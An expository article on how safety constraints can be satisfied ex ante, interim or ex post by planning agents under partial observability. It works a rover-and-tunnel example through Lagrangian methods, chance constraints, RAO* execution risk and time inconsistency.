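# Ex-ante versus ex-post satisfaction of safety constraints under partial observability

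## Hidden states, beliefs and three ways to satisfy a safety constraint

A safety constraint limits how much harm an agent may cause. The agent can be a robot, a piece of software or anything else that takes one action after another. If it can see everything relevant in its surroundings, it can tell at each step whether it is in danger. Under partial observability, its sensors give incomplete or noisy information, so several situations fit what it has seen and it can only estimate the danger using probabilities. The harm that follows can differ from that estimate. A robot may act carefully on the evidence it has and still break something, or ignore a warning and cause no harm.

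This makes the statement "the agent met its safety constraint" ambiguous. Ex-ante satisfaction means that the constraint holds on average, or with the required probability, as computed from the agent's belief before it has observed anything. Interim satisfaction means that the constraint holds when the same kind of calculation is redone after every observation the agent may receive. Ex-post satisfaction means that the actual cost incurred in the true states of a run, one execution from start to finish, stays within the limit.

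Economists also use the terms ex ante, interim and ex post to study incomplete information, where people know things about themselves that others do not. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) compares six concepts of efficiency, which differ in the stage at which one evaluates people's welfare and in whether incentives count as a constraint. In economics, ex ante is the stage before people learn their own private information, interim is the stage when each person knows only their own, and ex post is the stage when everyone knows everything. For an agent with a safety limit, "ex post" refers to the facts of the run, whether or not anybody knows them, because the agent may never learn the true state, even after the run is over.

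### The constrained POMDP

The usual formal setting is the constrained partially observable Markov decision process (constrained POMDP). A POMDP is the standard model of acting on incomplete information, and the constrained version adds a limit on some cost.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces the model with a robot in a large office building. The robot sometimes overshoots when it turns, and its sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. It may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, but unable to tell which. The robot's actual position is the true state s, and its sensor reading is the observation o. At each step the agent takes an action a, the true state changes to s′ with probability T(s, a, s′), and the agent receives observation o with probability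 Z(s′, a, o). The agent never observes s′ directly, but it can keep a belief b, which gives each possible true state s a probability b(s) based on all past observations and actions.

Bayes' rule turns the old belief into the new one:

b′(s′) = Z(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ P(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability that the action has taken the agent to each state. Multiplying by Z then gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

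Kaelbling and colleagues give a small example, a corridor of four squares in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The agent starts with probability one third on each of the other squares. It tries to move east, which works 90% of the time and otherwise moves it west. If it hits the wall at either end, it stays where it is. After this move, the probabilities for the four squares are about 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30. The agent then sees that it is not at the goal, and rescaling the remaining probabilities gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east, again with no goal in sight, the easternmost square has probability 0.736, so the agent has learned a good deal about where it is even though it has seen only identical squares. Kaelbling and colleagues also point out that a properly computed belief completely summarizes the past, in that no further detail of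 the history would improve the agent's information about the current state.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to each belief or, more generally, to each history of observations and actions. A reward function R(s, a) measures how useful action a is when the true state is s. An ordinary POMDP planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

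*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) defines the safety constraint using a non-negative cost C(s, a) for taking action a in true state s, and a limit ĉ. The planner still maximises reward, but only among policies whose expected total cost, computed from the starting belief b₀, is at most ĉ. (A discount factor may make later costs count for slightly less, but the example below has a single costly step and can ignore it.) *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent definition with the same structure, in which the cost depends on the true state and the policy depends on the history. The textbook constraint is ex ante because, in both definitions, the limit applies to an expectation taken at the start.

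Since the agent does not know s, it cannot look up C(s, a) directly when it plans. It uses the belief cost, the average of the true cost over the belief:

C(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) C(s, a)

A belief that puts probability 0.3 on a state with cost 10 and 0.7 on a state with cost 0 has a belief cost of 3, the probability-weighted average, although neither state costs 3. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, call this average the conventional definition of belief cost, but object that a low average can hide dangerous states.

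### A rover at the mouth of a cave

Ho and colleagues illustrate the constraint with a rover that must get through a cave by one of two tunnels. Tunnel A has the higher expected reward but may be rocky, and driving over rocks damages the wheels, at a cost of 10. Tunnel B is certainly free of rocks. The limit on expected total cost is 5. The rover's initial belief is that tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.5. Its terrain sensor is right 80% of the time.

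Suppose the rover takes one reading of tunnel A before it decides. Out of 100 such caves, 50 have a rocky tunnel A, and the sensor returns "rocky" in 40 of them and "clear" in the other 10. In the 50 caves with a clear tunnel A, it returns "clear" in 40 and "rocky" in 10. The sensor therefore returns "rocky" in 50 of the 100 caves, and tunnel A is actually rocky in 40 of those 50. After a rocky reading, the belief that tunnel A is rocky rises to 0.8 and the expected cost of driving through it rises to 8, well over the limit. After a clear reading, the belief falls to 0.2 and the expected cost falls to 2.

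Consider three policies for the rover: always drive through tunnel A, drive through A only after a clear reading and otherwise use B, or always use B. Their costs follow from the numbers above.

| Policy | Average cost from the start | Highest expected cost after a reading | Highest cost in any run | Runs with damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 5 | 8 | 10 | 50% |
| A only after a clear reading | 1 | 2 | 10 | 10% |
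| Always B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Each test compares the matching column with the limit of 5. "Always A" just passes the ex-ante test, because its average cost equals the limit. It fails the interim test, because after a rocky reading the rover goes ahead with an expected cost of 8. It also fails the ex-post test in half of all runs, when the rover wrecks its wheels. "A only after a clear reading" comfortably passes the ex-ante and interim tests, but it fails the ex-post test in one run out of ten, when the sensor misses the rocks and the rover incurs the full cost of 10. "Always B" passes all three tests.

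The numbers in each row never fall from left to right across the three cost columns. This holds in general, because an average over readings cannot be higher than the worst reading's expected cost, and an expected cost cannot be higher than the worst cost that might occur. A policy that keeps every possible run within the limit therefore also meets the interim standard, and one that meets the interim standard also meets the ex-ante standard, provided that the total cost and the limit are the same throughout. The reverse does not hold, as the first two rows show. How much the choice of standard matters depends on the limit. "Always A" would also pass the interim test with a limit of 9, but it would fail all three tests with a limit of 4.

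Stricter standards reduce reward. "Always A" earns the most on average, "always B" the least, and the policy that follows the sensor earns an amount halfway between them because it uses each tunnel half the time. Among these three policies, the most rewarding one allowed is different under each standard. Ho and colleagues find the ex-ante standard unacceptable for safety-critical uses because an optimal policy can drive the rover into a tunnel that is probably rocky when a safe one is open. They also consider a ban on any violation in any run too conservative for agents that cannot avoid uncertainty, and argue for the interim standard as a middle course. The rover example gives some support to both objections. Under the ban, a rover with an imperfect sensor can never enter tunnel A while even a small chance of rocks remains, however many clear readings it collects.

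Whether a policy passes also depends on what the limit restricts. A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation instead of the average cost. Suppose the rover's operators allow at most a 10% probability of damage. From the starting belief, "A only after a clear reading" has exactly a 10% probability of damage, because half of its runs go through tunnel B at no risk, so it meets the limit. After a clear reading, though, the probability of damage in tunnel A is 20%, so the policy fails the interim test.

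### What stays equal and what differs

A belief cost is the true expected cost when the belief comes from a correct model of how the world moves and how the sensors respond, because the belief's probabilities are then the true ones. Kaelbling and colleagues make this argument for rewards, in response to the worry that an agent could seem to earn them just by thinking well of its own situation. The same argument answers the worry that a constraint on belief costs is too easy to satisfy because it measures harm by what the agent believes.

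It rests on the law of total expectation, according to which one can compute an average by first averaging within groups and then averaging over the groups. Here each group is a history hₜ, everything the agent has observed and done up to step t. Within a group the agent's belief bₜ is fixed. If the belief is correct, it gives the actual frequencies of the true states among all runs with that history. The choice of action aₜ depends only on the history, and perhaps on a random draw by the agent that has nothing to do with the hidden state. The belief cost is then exactly the average true cost within the group, and averaging over histories gives

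E[C(bₜ, aₜ)] = E[ E[C(sₜ, aₜ) | hₜ, aₜ] ] = E[C(sₜ, aₜ)]

The equality holds at every step, so it holds for the total over a run. For "always A", the belief cost is 8 in half of the runs and 2 in the other half, which averages 5. The true cost is 10 in half of the runs and 0 in the other half, which also averages 5. For "A only after a clear reading", both averages are 1. An agent with correct beliefs therefore cannot understate its average harm by measuring it in belief costs. This result depends on the beliefs being correct, and practical systems meet that condition only approximately. The agents that Zaccaria and colleagues study, for instance, remember a limited window of recent observations, so they only approximate the exact belief.

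The averages are equal, but the standards apply at different times. The ex-ante test applies once, at the start, so a good prospect after one observation can offset a bad prospect after another, as the 2 offsets the 8. The same problem can arise without hidden states. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study agents that see the true state at every step, and they object that the usual constraint applies only from the initial state. A policy can satisfy that constraint overall and still behave unacceptably after certain histories. In their example, a robot arrives in a narrow passage near people, where the collision risk from that point on matters much more than the average over the whole deployment. They therefore bound the expected future cost after every history that the policy can reach.

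The other difference is how much spread each standard tolerates around the average. Under "always A", the belief costs of 8 and 2 lie 3 away from their mean of 5, while the true costs of 10 and 0 lie 5 away from it. The variance of the true cost, which is its average squared distance from the mean, is therefore 25. The reading accounts for 9 of this. The remaining 16 is uncertainty that the rover still has after the reading, and no interim test based on averages limits it directly. Partial observability matters most here. If the rover could see the terrain, its expected cost in tunnel A would be either 10 or 0 before it moved, and in this cave the interim and ex-post standards would coincide. They can differ in other settings, because the outcomes of an agent's actions may depend on chance even if it sees everything. In tunnel A, the cost depends only on whether the rocks are there, so all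 of the remaining spread comes from the rover's ignorance of the terrain.

Pariente and Indelman address this leftover uncertainty by having the planner use the conditional value at risk of the cost instead of its average over the whole belief. This measure is the average cost over the worst fraction of the belief, and the designer chooses the fraction. After a clear reading, the average cost of tunnel A is 2 over the whole belief, 4 over the worst half and 10 over the worst fifth. If the rover's operators applied the limit of 5 to this measure, tunnel A would be off limits even after a clear reading for any fraction smaller than two fifths. The measure is still calculated from the belief before anyone knows how the run will end. It makes the interim test stricter, and a small enough fraction rules out every action that could go wrong.

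### Guarantees and verdicts

So far the tests have mostly applied to policies, and the ex-post column needed the qualification "in every run" to fit among them. This is because a statement about safety can be either a guarantee about a policy, which covers all the runs the policy could produce, or a verdict on one finished run.

In safe reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error under safety limits, which researchers state as guarantees about the policy. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven common constraints, including a limit on expected total cost, a limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and a requirement that total cost stay within its limit with probability 1. They write each constraint as a function of the policy that must not exceed zero. A policy therefore satisfies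 or violates each constraint before anyone runs it, including the probability-1 requirement, which turns the ex-post standard into a guarantee.

A single run can satisfy the ex-post standard without any such guarantee. Half of the rover's runs under "always A" end with intact wheels and a cost of 0. Those runs stayed within the cost limit, but the policy does not keep the wheels intact on every run. Similarly, an ex-ante or interim guarantee does not determine whether a particular run will stay within the limit, since only a guarantee that covers every run can do that.

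An overseer, meaning whoever must decide whether the agent met its safety requirement, can also ask about a finished run whether the choice was justified when the agent made it. Take the interim standard as the measure, so that entering tunnel A is justified if the expected cost at that moment was at most 5. Justified and unjustified choices can each end with or without harm, and "always A" produces all four combinations:

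| The rover's choice | No damage | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Enters A after a clear reading (justified) | 40% of runs | 10% of runs |
| Enters A after a rocky reading (unjustified) | 10% of runs | 40% of runs |

The policy that follows the sensor leaves the top row unchanged and replaces the bottom row with trips through tunnel B. Damage still occurs in 10% of runs, but only from choices that were justified at the time.

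The same four combinations occur outside robotics. The teaching page *Decision Chain* describes going without car insurance for a year and having no accident as a poor decision that turned out well. Someone who applies for an appealing job and doesn't get it made a good decision that turned out badly, and would be right to apply again. Still, the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) calls it natural to judge decisions by their results, and describes a company that rates its hiring decisions by how well the new employees perform, regardless of how carefully or fairly it chose them.

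An overseer who looked only at outcomes would group the two damaged rovers together, even though one had a clear reading and the other a rocky one. If the overseer looked only at choices, the rover that lost its wheels after a clear reading would be indistinguishable from the one that kept them after the same reading. The label "unjustified" in the table is also open to dispute, because it presupposes the interim standard. A defender of the ex-ante standard can reply that the operators approved a whole policy with an average cost of 5, including what the rover would do after a rocky reading, and that the rover carried it out.

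## Judging a policy from its starting belief

The reply that the operators approved a whole policy is strongest when they will use that policy many times. Suppose they send a thousand rovers into separate caves and pay for every damaged set of wheels. They write the software once, before any rover has taken a reading, and their repair bill depends on the total damage across the fleet. If the average cost is 5 per rover, the bill comes to about 5,000, whichever caves turn out to be rocky. Damage after a rocky reading costs them no more than the same damage after a clear one. A limit on the average, computed from the starting belief, therefore constrains the quantity they care about and leaves the planner otherwise free.

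Ho and colleagues object that, under the ex-ante standard, a rover can enter a tunnel that is probably rocky. The operators can also answer this objection by lowering the limit. At a limit of 1 instead of 5, "A only after a clear reading" becomes the most rewarding policy that passes the ex-ante test, and no rover ignores its sensor. On this view, the problem with "always A" came from a generous limit, not from evaluating the constraint at the starting belief.

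Stricter standards may also leave the designer with nothing to deploy. If tunnel B had even a 1% chance of rocks, a ban on damage in any run would keep every rover at the cave entrance. Long tasks make this worse. An agent that is 99% safe at each step, independently of the other steps, has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a violation. For this reason, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2022), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, object that a fixed requirement on the probability of a safe run becomes harder to meet as the planner looks further ahead. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) addresses a similar difficulty in a planner that prefers actions whose estimated probability of failure is below a threshold. If the threshold is too strict, there may be no such action, so the planner starts from the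 designer's target and adjusts the threshold as it searches. A limit on average cost can also be too low for any policy to meet, but it is less restrictive, because low costs in easy caves offset higher costs in hard ones.

### Putting a price on harm

In symbols, the expected-cost problem is to choose the policy that solves

maximise E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ĉ

with both expectations computed from the starting belief b₀. In their 2024 survey, Wachi and colleagues count this among the most popular formulations in safe reinforcement learning. They put its popularity down to its form. Expected total cost has the same structure as expected total reward, so a method that can estimate one can also estimate the other, or a weighted combination of the two.

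The weighted combination leads to the Lagrangian method, which replaces the limit on average cost with a penalty of λ, the Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of cost. The planner then looks for the policy with the highest score, which is average reward minus λ times average cost. In the cave example, tunnel A has a reward of 12, tunnel B has a reward of 4, and the limit on average cost is 3.

| Policy | Average reward | Average cost | Score at λ = 0.8 | Score at λ = 1.2 |
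|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 12 | 5 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| A only after a clear reading | 8 | 1 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Always B | 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Nobody knows the right price in advance. The usual procedure raises it when the best-scoring policy costs too much and lowers it when that policy has allowance to spare:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average cost − limit))

Here the step size η is 0.2. When the Lagrange multiplier is 0, "always A" has the highest score. Its average cost is 2 over the limit, so the multiplier rises by 0.4. "Always A" still scores highest at 0.4 and 0.8, so the multiplier rises to 1.2, where the policy that follows the sensor scores highest. That policy's average cost is 2 below the limit, so the multiplier falls back to 0.8 and "always A" scores highest again. The multiplier then alternates between 0.8 and 1.2 for as long as the procedure runs, and the selected policy alternates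 with it.

The average cost over these rounds is 3, although neither policy costs 3. A designer who stopped the procedure and deployed the current policy would get one that either exceeds the limit or uses only a third of it. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) uses a similar method that adjusts the policy and the penalty weight together, and its proven guarantees also hold on average.

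The two policies tie when the multiplier is 1, and each then scores 7. At this multiplier, a policy that keeps within the limit has at most 3 deducted from its reward and scores at most 7, so its reward cannot exceed 10. Chen and colleagues interpret the multiplier as a measure of how hard the constraint is to satisfy. It also gives the rate at which relaxing the limit raises the highest possible reward. In this cave, relaxing the limit from 3 to 4 would raise that reward from 10 to 11.

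Using the same λ in every situation is also the best argument for the ex-ante standard as a way of managing total harm. After a clear reading, tunnel A offers 8 more reward than tunnel B for an expected cost of 2, or 4 units of reward per unit of cost. After a rocky reading, the same 8 units of reward carry an expected cost of 8, or 1 unit of reward per unit of cost. The planner compares both rates with the same λ, so it accepts expected cost where it gains the most reward per unit. A separate cap on each situation can't do this, because a cap of 5 would rule out an expected cost of 6 that brings a large benefit and permit an expected cost of 4 that brings almost none.

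A designer could instead drop the limit and pick a penalty by hand. Chen and colleagues warn that a fixed penalty does not in general lead to the same policy as the constraint, and that tuning it takes time and human effort. In the cave, every penalty between 1 and 4 produces the policy that follows the sensor, and every penalty below 1 produces "always A", so no penalty reliably produces an average cost of 3.

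### Why the best policy may toss a coin

The highest possible reward under the limit of 3 is 10, but none of the policies in the table reaches it. "Always A" breaks the limit, and "A only after a clear reading" earns 8. The rover can reach 10 by randomising. After a clear reading it enters tunnel A. After a rocky reading it tosses a fair coin and enters A on heads, B on tails. Its average cost is then

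0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 8 = 3

and it enters tunnel A in three quarters of all runs, for an average reward of 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 4 = 10. The operators would get the same averages by installing "always A" on half of the fleet and the policy that follows the sensor on the other half.

Randomising helps because deterministic policies can only reach certain costs, and a limit that falls between two of them leaves some of the allowance unused. Here those costs are 0, 1, 4 and 5 (the 4 belongs to a perverse policy that enters A only after a rocky reading). If the only choices were a safe action that earns nothing and an action with cost 4 that earns 100, a deterministic policy under a limit of 3 would earn nothing, while a randomised policy could take the risky action three quarters of the time and earn 75 on average. The gap grows with the risky action's reward. Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues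 (2018), in *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*, note that deterministic policies can be arbitrarily worse than randomised ones.

A linear program, an optimisation problem whose goal and restrictions are all weighted sums of the unknowns, finds the right mixture without a search over prices. Let x be the share of runs in which the rover gets a clear reading and enters A, and y the share in which it gets a rocky reading and enters A. Each is at most 0.5. The average cost is 2x + 8y and the average reward is 4 + 8x + 8y. Entering A adds the same reward after either reading but less cost after a clear one, so the solution first raises x to 0.5. The remaining 2 units of allowed cost then permit y = 0.25, which is half of the rocky readings, so the rover flips a fair coin when the reading is rocky.

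In larger problems, the number of histories grows too quickly to list them all, so Chatterjee and colleagues propose a planner that explores promising histories by simulation. It builds a tree from them and solves a linear program on that tree to get the probabilities of the next actions.

The ex-ante standard looks odd during a run in which the coin lands heads. The rover then enters a tunnel that it believes is rocky with probability 0.8, and it does so only because other runs leave some of the allowance unused. A planner that started afresh after the rocky reading, with a limit of 3 from that point on, would enter A with probability 3/8 instead of 1/2. This mismatch is known as time inconsistency.

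### Limiting the probability of failure

Policies with the same average cost can spread the harm differently. A rover that scrapes its wheels on every trip, at a cost of 5 each time, meets an average limit of 5, and so does one that wrecks them on half its trips, at a cost of 10 each time. Chen and colleagues consider limits on average cost often unsuitable for safety-critical uses because such limits can allow violations in every run. Chatterjee and colleagues make a related point about rewards. A policy that yields 10,000 in one run out of a hundred and nothing in the rest has a higher average than one that yields 100 in ninety-nine runs out of a hundred, though many people would prefer the second.

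The alternative is a chance constraint. To state one formally, Moss and colleagues have the designer list the combinations of true state and action that count as failures, the failure set F, and choose a limit Δ:

P( (sₜ, aₜ) is in F at some step t | b₀, π ) ≤ Δ

Moss and colleagues add that people find such limits intuitive because industries like aviation and finance often state requirements as a target probability of failure.

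A chance constraint combines two of the three standards, giving an ex-ante guarantee about ex-post events. Failure is an ex-post event, so a rover that drives over rocks has failed even if it was confident that the tunnel was clear. The probability of failure is calculated from the starting belief, because nobody knows before a run which true states the rover will pass through.

"A only after a clear reading" just meets the 10% limit, but "always A" violates it because it leads to damage in half of its runs. In this cave, a limit of 1 on average cost would have the same effect, because damage has a cost of 10 and can happen only once per run. The two kinds of limit differ when a run can contain several failures, because an average counts every failure, while a chance constraint treats a run with ten failures the same as a run with one.

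Planners still often use an average in place of the probability that a run ever becomes unsafe. Wachi and colleagues call it quite challenging to solve for that probability directly, and report that most of the work they surveyed relies on approximations or extra assumptions. One approximation uses the fact that the probability of at least one violation is never higher than the expected number of violations. Chen and colleagues show that keeping the average share of unsafe steps at or below 0.1% is enough to guarantee that 90% of 100-step runs are safe throughout. This test is sound but strict. A policy that becomes unsafe in 5% of runs and then stays unsafe for 50 steps meets the 10% chance constraint, but its average share of unsafe steps is 2.5%. Chen and colleagues therefore work with the probability itself, and prove that the reward lost by using the average shrinks to zero when the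 designer allows no risk.

### Execution risk

A chance constraint limits the probability of failure. *RAO* (Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) calls this probability execution risk and derives it for agents that cannot see the true state. The execution risk of a policy at a belief b, written er(b), is the probability of at least one failure from that point to the end of the run. The derivation below follows Zhitnikov and Indelman's version, in which failure depends only on the state.

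Let r(b) be the probability that the agent is in an unsafe state now, which is the sum of b(s) over the unsafe states. A run with a failure either fails now, or is safe now and fails later, so

er(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) × P(failure later | safe now)

To work out the last term, the planner needs the belief of an agent that has been safe so far. It sets the probability of every unsafe state to zero and divides the rest by 1 − r(b), so that the probabilities again add up to 1. Call the result b_safe. From there the policy takes its action a, the world moves, and an observation o arrives. Bayes' rule turns b_safe into a new belief bₒ for each possible observation, which gives the recursion

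er(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) × Σₒ P(o | b_safe, a) er(bₒ)

At the last step no later failure is possible, so er(b) = r(b), and the planner can work backwards from there to b₀.

Removing the unsafe states prevents the planner from counting the same danger twice. If tunnel A consists of two stretches that are either both rocky or both clear, the rover has a 20% probability of damage on the first stretch after a clear reading. If it survives, the tunnel must be clear, so the second stretch adds no risk and the execution risk stays at 20%. Since half of all readings are clear, the risk from the starting belief is 10%. A planner that kept the old belief for the second stretch would calculate an execution risk of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36%, or 18% from the starting belief, and would reject a policy that meets the limit.

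Moss and colleagues combine the probabilities of present and future failure with the formula p + (1 − p)p′, and state that it assumes the two failures are independent. When they are not, the formula can underestimate the risk. If exactly one of two stretches is rocky and the rover cannot tell which, driving through both is certain to damage it, but the formula gives a 75% chance of damage.

The belief b_safe is used for the calculation and may differ from the agent's actual belief. An agent that can fail without noticing must keep the unsafe states in its own belief. Zhitnikov and Indelman point out that the planner then has to track two beliefs for the same history, one for reward and one for risk, and that the two predict different observations. Under full observability the agent knows its state, so the planner does not need two beliefs. For that case, *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained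 Stochastic Shortest Path* (2023) uses the same recursion over states and expresses execution risk as a weighted sum of probability flows, in which each state passes on only the share that has not yet failed. Chance constraints of this kind can therefore also be included in a linear program.

### How RAO* discards risky branches

Santana and colleagues' algorithm, RAO*, searches forward from the starting belief through a tree of actions and possible observations. It estimates the reward and risk beyond the part it has explored. Both estimates are optimistic, so the risk estimate never exceeds the lowest achievable risk. If a branch exceeds the risk limit even on that estimate, every way of continuing it would too, so RAO* discards the branch without exploring it.

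Each branch gets an allowance that depends on the others. With Pᵢ as the probability of observation i, computed from b_safe, the risk after that observation can be at most

[ (Δ − r(b)) ÷ (1 − r(b)) − Σⱼ Pⱼ r(bⱼ) ] ÷ Pᵢ

where the sum covers every observation j other than i. In words, the planner starts with the limit, subtracts the risk the agent is running already and the least it must run after other observations, and divides what is left by how often observation i occurs. At the mouth of the cave the rover runs no immediate risk, and each reading has probability 0.5, so with a limit of 10% the allowance after either reading is 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 20%. Entering tunnel A after a rocky reading carries a risk of 80%, so that branch goes. After a clear reading the risk is exactly 20%, and the branch stays.

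A safe plan must pass this test, but Zhitnikov and Indelman stress that passing does not guarantee safety. If both readings led to a risk of 15%, each branch would be within its allowance of 20%, but the whole plan's risk would also be 15%, which is above the limit. The planner therefore still has to add up the risk of the branches it keeps. Accounting for this dependence between branches takes a lot of computation. Ayton and Williams (2018) explain in *Vulcan* that the best action in one state depends on the probability of failure in the rest of the policy. This had limited earlier methods without strong heuristics to problems of at most millions of states.

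Chatterjee and colleagues identify two further weaknesses in RAO*. It considers only deterministic policies, so it misses mixtures like the rover's coin toss. It also treats unexplored branches optimistically, so it can understate the risk if someone stops the search early. In their example, the risk limit is two thirds, and the interrupted search estimates a risk of one quarter for a plan whose true risk is three quarters.

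It is also somewhat unclear where RAO* applies its limit. Zhitnikov and Indelman describe it as enforcing a bound from the starting belief and from every later belief at which the agent still has to act. If the later bounds were also 10%, the rover could not enter tunnel A even after a clear reading, and the constraint would become an interim one. They also note that nobody has settled how to choose the limits for later steps.

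In *Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments*, Huang, Hong and colleagues (2019) tested RAO* in a driving simulator. The planner received the other vehicles' positions but had to infer their drivers' intentions, and it replanned at each step from its current belief. In a lane-changing task with 1,000 trials per planner, a risk limit of 0.1% led to no collisions and an average time of 24.67 seconds. A limit of 1% led to collisions in 0.2% of trials and an average time of 23.19 seconds. A cautious planner that assigned equal probability to every manoeuvre by the other cars also avoided all collisions, but took 26.74 seconds.

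These results are consistent with the limits, though they are weaker evidence for the stricter one. A planner with a true collision rate of 0.1% would have a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a collision. The limit also applied to each new plan, which covered only two manoeuvres in this task, so the risk over a whole drive could add up to more than 0.1%. The calculation depends on the belief it starts from. In a left-turn task, Huang and colleagues made the same algorithm always assume that the oncoming car was slowing down, and only 56.8% of its turns were collision-free.

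### A thousand rovers and one owner

For a fleet of a thousand rovers in separate caves, a 10% chance constraint means an expected total of at most 100 damaged rovers. The number damaged under "A only after a clear reading" would be between about 80 and 120 in 95% of such fleets. It would exceed 100 nearly half the time, since the constraint limits only the expected number. Operators who have 100 sets of spare wheels and want to be 95% sure that these will be enough need a policy with a probability of damage of about 8.5% or less.

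The fleet's result is this predictable only because the caves are separate. If all thousand rovers entered the same cave, each with its own sensor reading, the expected number of damaged rovers would still be 100. But about 200 would misread tunnel A and lose their wheels if it was rocky, and none would if it was clear. Under "always A", the whole fleet would either be wrecked or survive. A shared fault in the sensors or the software would link the runs in a similar way. The argument from many runs therefore requires the runs to be independent, which a designer who installs one policy everywhere cannot take for granted.

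The owner of a single rover cannot average over a fleet. If the starting belief is correct, the 10% is a real probability before the reading, and the owner can use it to decide whether to send the rover or how much to pay for insurance. But the owner will never see the average cost of 1, because the actual cost will be either 0 or 10. After the reading, the risk is either 20% or zero, so the 10% no longer applies.

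The gap can be much wider than this. Zhitnikov and Indelman give an example in which the required safety probability is 70% and the agent receives one of three equally likely observations, after which its probability of being safe is 10%, 100% or 100%. The average is exactly 70%, so the plan satisfies the ex-ante constraint, even though an agent that receives the first observation has a 90% probability of failure.

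## Requiring the constraint to hold after every observation

By the time an agent acts, its observations have ruled out some of the possibilities its plan allowed for. The interim standard requires each action to satisfy the constraint given the possibilities that remain. An early argument for this standard concerns agents that see the true state.

Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, constructed a problem whose only optimal policy violates Bellman's principle of optimality, under which the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from any state the plan has reached. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) reproduce the example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. The agent first enters one of two branches with equal probability. In one branch, it has no choices and spends 20% of its time in bad states. In the other, it chooses between action a, which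 earns $10 per step, and action b, which earns $20 per step but leads to bad states 10% of the time. The constraint limits the expected share of time in bad states to 12.5%.

An agent that started at the choice would take action b, since 0.1 is within the limit and b gives twice the reward. An agent that reaches the choice from the beginning must take action a, because b would make the average over both branches 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, which is over the limit. The branch with the 0.2 still rules out the better action, even though that branch can no longer happen when the agent makes its choice.

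### A different limit in each branch

Chong and colleagues reply that the policy is still optimal at the choice, but for a modified limit. If f is the fraction of time in bad states after the choice, the whole policy meets the original limit when

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × f ≤ 0.125

which means that f can be at most 0.05. The other branch has used up 0.075 of the allowance, and only action a keeps within what is left. Chong and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under standard optimality conditions, a policy that is optimal from the start remains optimal at every state it can reach, provided that the limit there takes account of the costs in other branches. Bellman's principle then survives in a weaker form, in which the remaining decisions are optimal for a problem whose limit has changed along the way.

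They describe the missing 0.075 as "spent", although the agent has not incurred it, because it covers harm in a branch that the agent has escaped. Chong and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and cite time consistency, the requirement that decisions should not depend on scenarios the decision-maker already knows cannot happen.

Their "squander or save" example makes the modified limit harder to accept. A person wants to be broke at most 30% of the time on average, and has a small probability ε of winning the lottery. Without a win, the person can avoid buying a yacht and be broke only 20% of the time, which leaves some of the allowance unused. All of it then goes to the rare case of a win, where the limit becomes

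0.2 + 0.1 ÷ ε

With one chance in a hundred of winning, this comes to 10.2, or 1,020% of the time. Nobody can be broke more than 100% of the time, so the winner can squander everything without violating the constraint. The winner has this freedom only because winning was unlikely, regardless of the size of the prize.

Chong and colleagues conclude that a limit should apply only to what a decision can affect. In Haviv's example, this means applying the 0.125 limit separately to the results of actions a and b, which permits action b. But the average from the start is then 0.15, so an owner of many such systems would see more total harm than the original limit allowed. Haviv's own remedy, a limit on every path the process might take, leaves no permissible policy in this example because half of the paths enter the branch with the 0.2.

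### Stochastic self-destruction

For the rover under "always A", with its limit of 5, the same calculation strangely raises the limit after a rocky reading, which is a warning, and lowers it after a clear one. The modified limit is (5 − 0.5 × 2) ÷ 0.5 = 8 after a rocky reading and (5 − 0.5 × 8) ÷ 0.5 = 2 after a clear reading.

Ho and colleagues call this behaviour stochastic self-destruction. With some probability, the agent reaches a point where it could still stay within the limit but deliberately exceeds it to earn more reward. The rover can enter tunnel A after a rocky reading because the low expected cost after a clear reading offsets the higher expected cost after a rocky one. Ho and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the constraint itself, since even a perfect algorithm would find this policy. Banning random choices would not prevent it, because the policy "always A" involves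 none.

The paper proves the point with a simplified problem that has its own payoffs. The agent can take a detour, which has a reward of 10 and a cost of 5, or approach two tunnels and take a reading. After the reading, tunnel A has a reward of 12 and an expected cost of either 8 or 2, with equal probability. Approaching the tunnels and always entering A therefore has an average cost of 5, the same as the detour, but a higher reward.

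If the agent plans afresh after a rocky reading, again with a limit of 5, it now rejects tunnel A and takes the other tunnel, which is less risky but earns less. The agent approached the tunnels for a reward that it will often decline to collect, and it would have done better to take the detour. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a planner that started afresh at every step earned an average of only 6.12.

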